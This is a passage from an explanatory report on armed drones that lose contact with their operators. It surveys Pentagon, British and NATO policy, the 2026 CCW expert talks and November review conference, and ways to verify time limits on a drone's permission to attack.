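The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The mission statement quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is about building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly and doesn't mention human control.

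The way the command chooses weapons could still affect human control. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its planners say "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems they expand. If they measure performance mainly by targets destroyed, a drone that stands down when its link fails will score lower than one that carries on. Exercises could correct for this by including attacks the drone should abandon and crediting it when it does.

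### Orders for soldiers who are out of contact

Armies managed broken communications long before they had drones. They set rules in advance, delegate decisions to whoever can still make them, and explain an operation's purpose so that subordinates can adapt.

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. Some are easy to turn into software. A ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital can become a boundary on a digital map, as long as the drone can determine its own position. A rule that allows force against someone who shows hostile intent is much harder to program, because it requires a judgment about what another person is about to do.

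Air-defence forces also use three weapons control orders, which commanders can change as the situation changes:

| Order | What crews may fire at | What a weapon would have to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they haven't identified as friendly | Friendly forces and civilians |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile | The enemy |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | An attack on itself or its unit |

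"Weapons free" is the most dangerous of the three to give a machine, because it can permit an attack on a target just because the target has not been identified. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that the lack of a friendly signal can be weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

A "weapons tight" order suits a drone that searches for one model of enemy radar. The order limits what the drone attacks, but it doesn't make the drone stop once the radar's crew has surrendered, because the radar is still an enemy model.

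"Weapons hold" forbids firing, with an exception for self-defence. A machine can easily follow the ban, but the exception is hard to apply because recognising self-defence depends on the enemy's conduct. An expendable drone doesn't need the exception, since nobody is aboard and it would destroy itself by attacking anyway. For such a drone, "hold" can mean that all attacks are forbidden.

All three orders can go out of date. If headquarters changes "free" to "hold" when a ceasefire begins, a crew that has lost contact may still be operating under "free". American air-defence doctrine addresses this by making a missile unit's own commander responsible for what it engages when the unit loses contact with higher headquarters. That commander may know less about the wider war than headquarters does, but can question a doubtful identification or decide to wait.

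Delegation doesn't work for a drone flying alone, because there is no person with it to take over. The closest safe equivalent is for the drone to switch to "hold" after a set time without contact.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. For example, a commander may want a radar destroyed so that transport aircraft can cross a valley at noon. A lieutenant who is still searching for it at one o'clock and knows that the aircraft have landed can work out that the attack no longer has a purpose.

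A drone can't draw that conclusion from the statement, but the commander can draw it in advance and set the drone's permission to expire at noon. She can therefore give the drone the parts of her intent that she can express as a time, a place or something it can detect, but not the part that covers situations she didn't think of.

Hepworth and colleagues would allow a machine some initiative, which is easier to reconcile with Oktenli's shrinking permission to attack if navigation and attack have separate rules. The army might lose a drone if the machine chooses a bad route, but a bad decision about an attack could kill people who had stopped fighting.

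### What have Britain, NATO and other militaries published?

British policy is less detailed than the American directive. *JDP 0-30.2*, a 2017 UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, set out the country's position on armed remotely piloted aircraft and on developing automated and autonomous platforms. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. The brigade's drone can recognise a radar but cannot understand why the commander wants it destroyed, so a promise not to build autonomous weapons, under that definition, would not cover the drone.

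The ministry has since archived that doctrine. In its 2022 policy on military AI, it opposed weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. This position covers more weapons than the doctrine did, but people can be involved through design, testing and planning. The policy therefore doesn't settle what a drone should do when it loses the link to its operator after launch.

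NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, as the Pentagon does. The principles have no specific rule for lost communications. Like the Pentagon's requirement, they also do not clearly cover a drone that correctly follows outdated orders, because the drone is behaving as intended.

Australia and the Netherlands emphasize control before an attack, but that alone doesn't determine whether a drone that has lost its link should continue, wait, return or disarm. Ukraine reportedly bans full autonomy in the final stage of some attacks. The ban covers who chooses the target, but not whether a pilot can still call off the attack.

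Armed forces may have stricter rules that they don't publish. They have good reason to keep some details secret, because an enemy who knew that a drone stood down after five minutes without contact would know how long to jam it. But a government could keep the length of the time limit secret and still publish a requirement that every such weapon have one.

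## What have states agreed internationally?

No treaty requires a weapon to stop attacking when it loses contact with its operator, apart from the old rules on mines and torpedoes. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, and in September 2026 they adopted a non-binding report. In November they agreed to spend two more years writing an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

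The talks take place under the CCW, which has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. The parties decide by consensus, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that this gives any state an effective veto. Consensus makes agreement slow and often vague. But any text the parties adopt has the consent of countries that build these weapons, which a treaty written by their critics might lack.

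### What did the experts adopt in September 2026?

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a "rolling text" that he kept revising. The group officially adopted its final report on Friday, September 4, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that can't comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on late changes that removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

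According to Human Rights Watch, the late changes also narrowed the scope of the elements from all international law to the law of war. The chair described the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be a little wider. Bangladesh had asked for broader wording partly because the law governing the use of force might be relevant. That law matters to a commander whose forces may fire only in self-defence, because the law of war alone might let her keep attacking an enemy radar after the danger had passed.

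For a weapon that has lost its link, the most important part is a list of practical measures for keeping control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 18, 2025, calls on states to:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
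- ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The December draft has no provision on lost communication. It also introduces these measures with "should" rather than "must".

On September 1, the draft still contained the limits on time and area and the ability to deactivate, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report among the meeting's documents, but neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account gives the adopted wording. The measures probably survived the final days in some form, since Human Rights Watch doesn't list them among the losses.

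Even the December wording wouldn't have stopped the brigade's drone from destroying the silent radar during a ceasefire. The commander could have complied with it, as with the Pentagon's rule on ending attacks, by limiting the drone to one attack on one type of radar, in one valley, within six hours, and setting it to self-destruct at the end of its flight. The ICRC told the September meeting that the measures set no maximum area or time.

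### Which weapons does the definition cover?

On the last day, the chair put on record how the group understood its definition. According to a United Nations transcript made with speech recognition, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. People choose a "specific group of targets" when they identify the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system picks objects within it, the system falls under the definition.

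A drone that hunts for any radar in a valley is therefore covered, while a weapon that can only finish an attack on the one radar its operator selected apparently isn't. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction, but the focus on capability could cover more weapons. If an Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, it seems to count as autonomous on the chair's reading, even when an operator approves every target.

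Negotiators also disagreed about weapons whose software decides when to strike a target that a person has chosen. One version of the definition would have excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected that the essential question is who chooses the target, because the critical judgment is complete once a person has chosen it.

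That makes sense for a drone in the last seconds of its dive, but not for one that may circle for hours until a radar selected by a person transmits again. The software determines when the drone attacks, and by then the reason for the attack may have disappeared. If the definition leaves such a weapon out, limits on how long autonomous attacks may last won't apply to it.

### Must control continue after launch?

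In September, delegations disagreed most sharply over what a person must still be able to do once a weapon is active. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of part of the debate, shows how far apart they were.

Ireland proposed that people should judge whether an attack complies with the law and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, and that the proposal seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy.

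Norway, which wanted to build on Ireland's wording, said the proposal didn't require constant control. It did require that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon when changed circumstances legally call for one. On this view, a commander who learns that a family is sheltering beside the radar but can't reach the drone lacks the control she needs. Norway also suggested limiting how many attacks a weapon may carry out before someone reauthorises it, so that authorisation would expire after a set number of attacks instead of a set time.

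Pakistan distinguished between taking care when preparing an attack and being able to control the weapon afterward. A commander who prepares diligently but has no power over what the weapon does next would still comply with a rule that requires only care.

Israel, by contrast, said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and mission planning, without continuous supervision. It regards existing law as sufficient and the measures on the list as tools to use "where appropriate". Canada also said that states shouldn't be obliged to apply all the measures together, although it accepted that control might be necessary during an attack as well as before it.

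In 2025 the United States objected to the concept of "human judgment and control", arguing that the term was new, that the law of war doesn't require it, and that states interpret it differently, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The United States wanted the states at the talks to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for meeting them. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but says each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

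Singapore's objection is convincing for a ship's gun defending against a missile. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for six hours, because a person has plenty of time to reconsider and the obstacle is the lost communications link. A rule could require that a person be able to intervene when an attack lasts long enough to make this practical, and rely on tight limits set beforehand when it doesn't.

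The group eventually settled on the phrase "control and human judgment". Israel had preferred this order because the reverse order might suggest continuous human control. Pakistan worried that the word "control" without "human" before it could let states claim that a machine was controlling itself.

### Stopping a weapon that never had a link

Two earlier texts address stopping a weapon more directly. In papers for the CCW talks, China lists being impossible to terminate as one characteristic of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding 2023 text led by the United States, calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

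The Molniya drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia apparently had no equipment for receiving an order, so nobody could have terminated them after launch. On a plain reading, that gives them one of the characteristics by which China defines an unacceptable weapon. But nobody can recall a HARM missile or a shell either. China avoids condemning all of these weapons by also listing other characteristics, including indiscriminate killing and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be unacceptable, a drone with fixed software would not count, because it doesn't learn.

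It is also unclear when China's test applies. The brigade's drone could be stopped at takeoff but not after its link failed, so it would pass if the test applies only to the design but fail once the link was lost if the test applies throughout the flight.

The Political Declaration has a different gap. If the Molniyas' software had malfunctioned, nobody could have deactivated them without a link, though an onboard fault detector might have shut them down. Like the similar Pentagon and NATO principles, the declaration also doesn't clearly cover a drone that attacks as programmed after a ceasefire.

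The December 2025 draft deals with missing links better than either, because it accepts a mechanism inside the weapon as an alternative to an order from outside. The difference is easiest to see by adding a self-destruct timer to a drone without a link:

| Text | No link and no timer | No link, but a self-destruct timer |
|---|---|---|
| China's termination criterion | Has one mark of an unacceptable weapon | Unclear, because the drone will stop but nobody can stop it |
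| Political Declaration | Inadequate if the drone malfunctions and can't shut itself down | Helps only if the timer runs out before the malfunction does harm |
| December 2025 draft | Doesn't meet the deactivation measure | Appears to meet it, however long the timer runs |

None of the three requires a drone without a link to stop when the reason for its attack ends. The draft comes closest, but negotiators would have to add a maximum time.

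### What did states decide in November?

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

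The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the group will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

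Supporters of a treaty had hoped to avoid such a delay. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that another mandate to deliberate wouldn't settle the outstanding issues. It wanted a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones before different national interpretations undermined the law. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

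The ICRC regretted the outcome. In August it had called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027, but had asked for two additions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as military radars.

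The second rule would exclude the propane tank that the drones at Zaporizhzhia may have been looking for. It would also reduce the danger of outdated information about a target's status, but it wouldn't protect the radar after a ceasefire.

The treaty has many more supporters in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for the negotiation of an instrument. At least 35 of them must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The vote doesn't bind any state, and a state can support "an instrument" without wanting a binding one. So the difference between the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted behind CCW negotiations in September and the 163 in October doesn't show that support for a treaty suddenly doubled.

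Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That would remove the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

### How could anyone check the software?

If states agreed that every armed drone must lose its permission to attack after ten minutes without human contact, a drone that complied with the rule could have the same wings, camera, computer and warhead as one that didn't.

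Investigators examining the Zaporizhzhia wreckage could not tell from the hardware alone which objects the software was designed to detect. They needed the code, which was unencrypted. Under a treaty, a country that broke the rules would have an extra reason to encrypt its code.

Inspections before a war would face a different problem. If 5% of a large stockpile had prohibited software, checking 59 drones chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

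1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

But technicians could load the prohibited software after the inspectors left. To detect this, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved software and later compare it with the software on a drone, without reading the code. This would show whether anyone had changed the software, but not whether the original version was safe, and inspectors would still need access to the drone.

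Governments are also reluctant to share the code. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The December draft contains no such request. Under the draft, each state handles its own legal reviews and investigations of possible violations, and exchanges of practices are voluntary. Stuart Russell told the Los Angeles Times that distrust between governments was a main reason for the slow progress on controlling military AI.

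Defining autonomous weapons by capability would spare inspectors from having to establish which mode a drone was using during an attack. But a drone with a camera and a powerful enough computer may need only a software update to gain an autonomous mode.

A physical safeguard would be easier to check than recognition software. If the timer sits on a separate circuit, as Oktenli recommends for the final check on permission, inspectors could test it without seeing how the drone identifies targets. They could fly an unarmed drone, cut its link and check whether it could still attack after ten minutes. They would need only a yes-or-no result, so the army could keep its exact time limit secret. For a drone that never had a link, the ten minutes would start at launch.

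A stated maximum wouldn't prevent an army from removing the circuit during a war, but defence ministries could require it in contracts and investigators could check recovered drones against it. The CCW's land-mine protocol already sets lifetimes and failure rates for scattered mines, which engineers can test without an international inspectorate.
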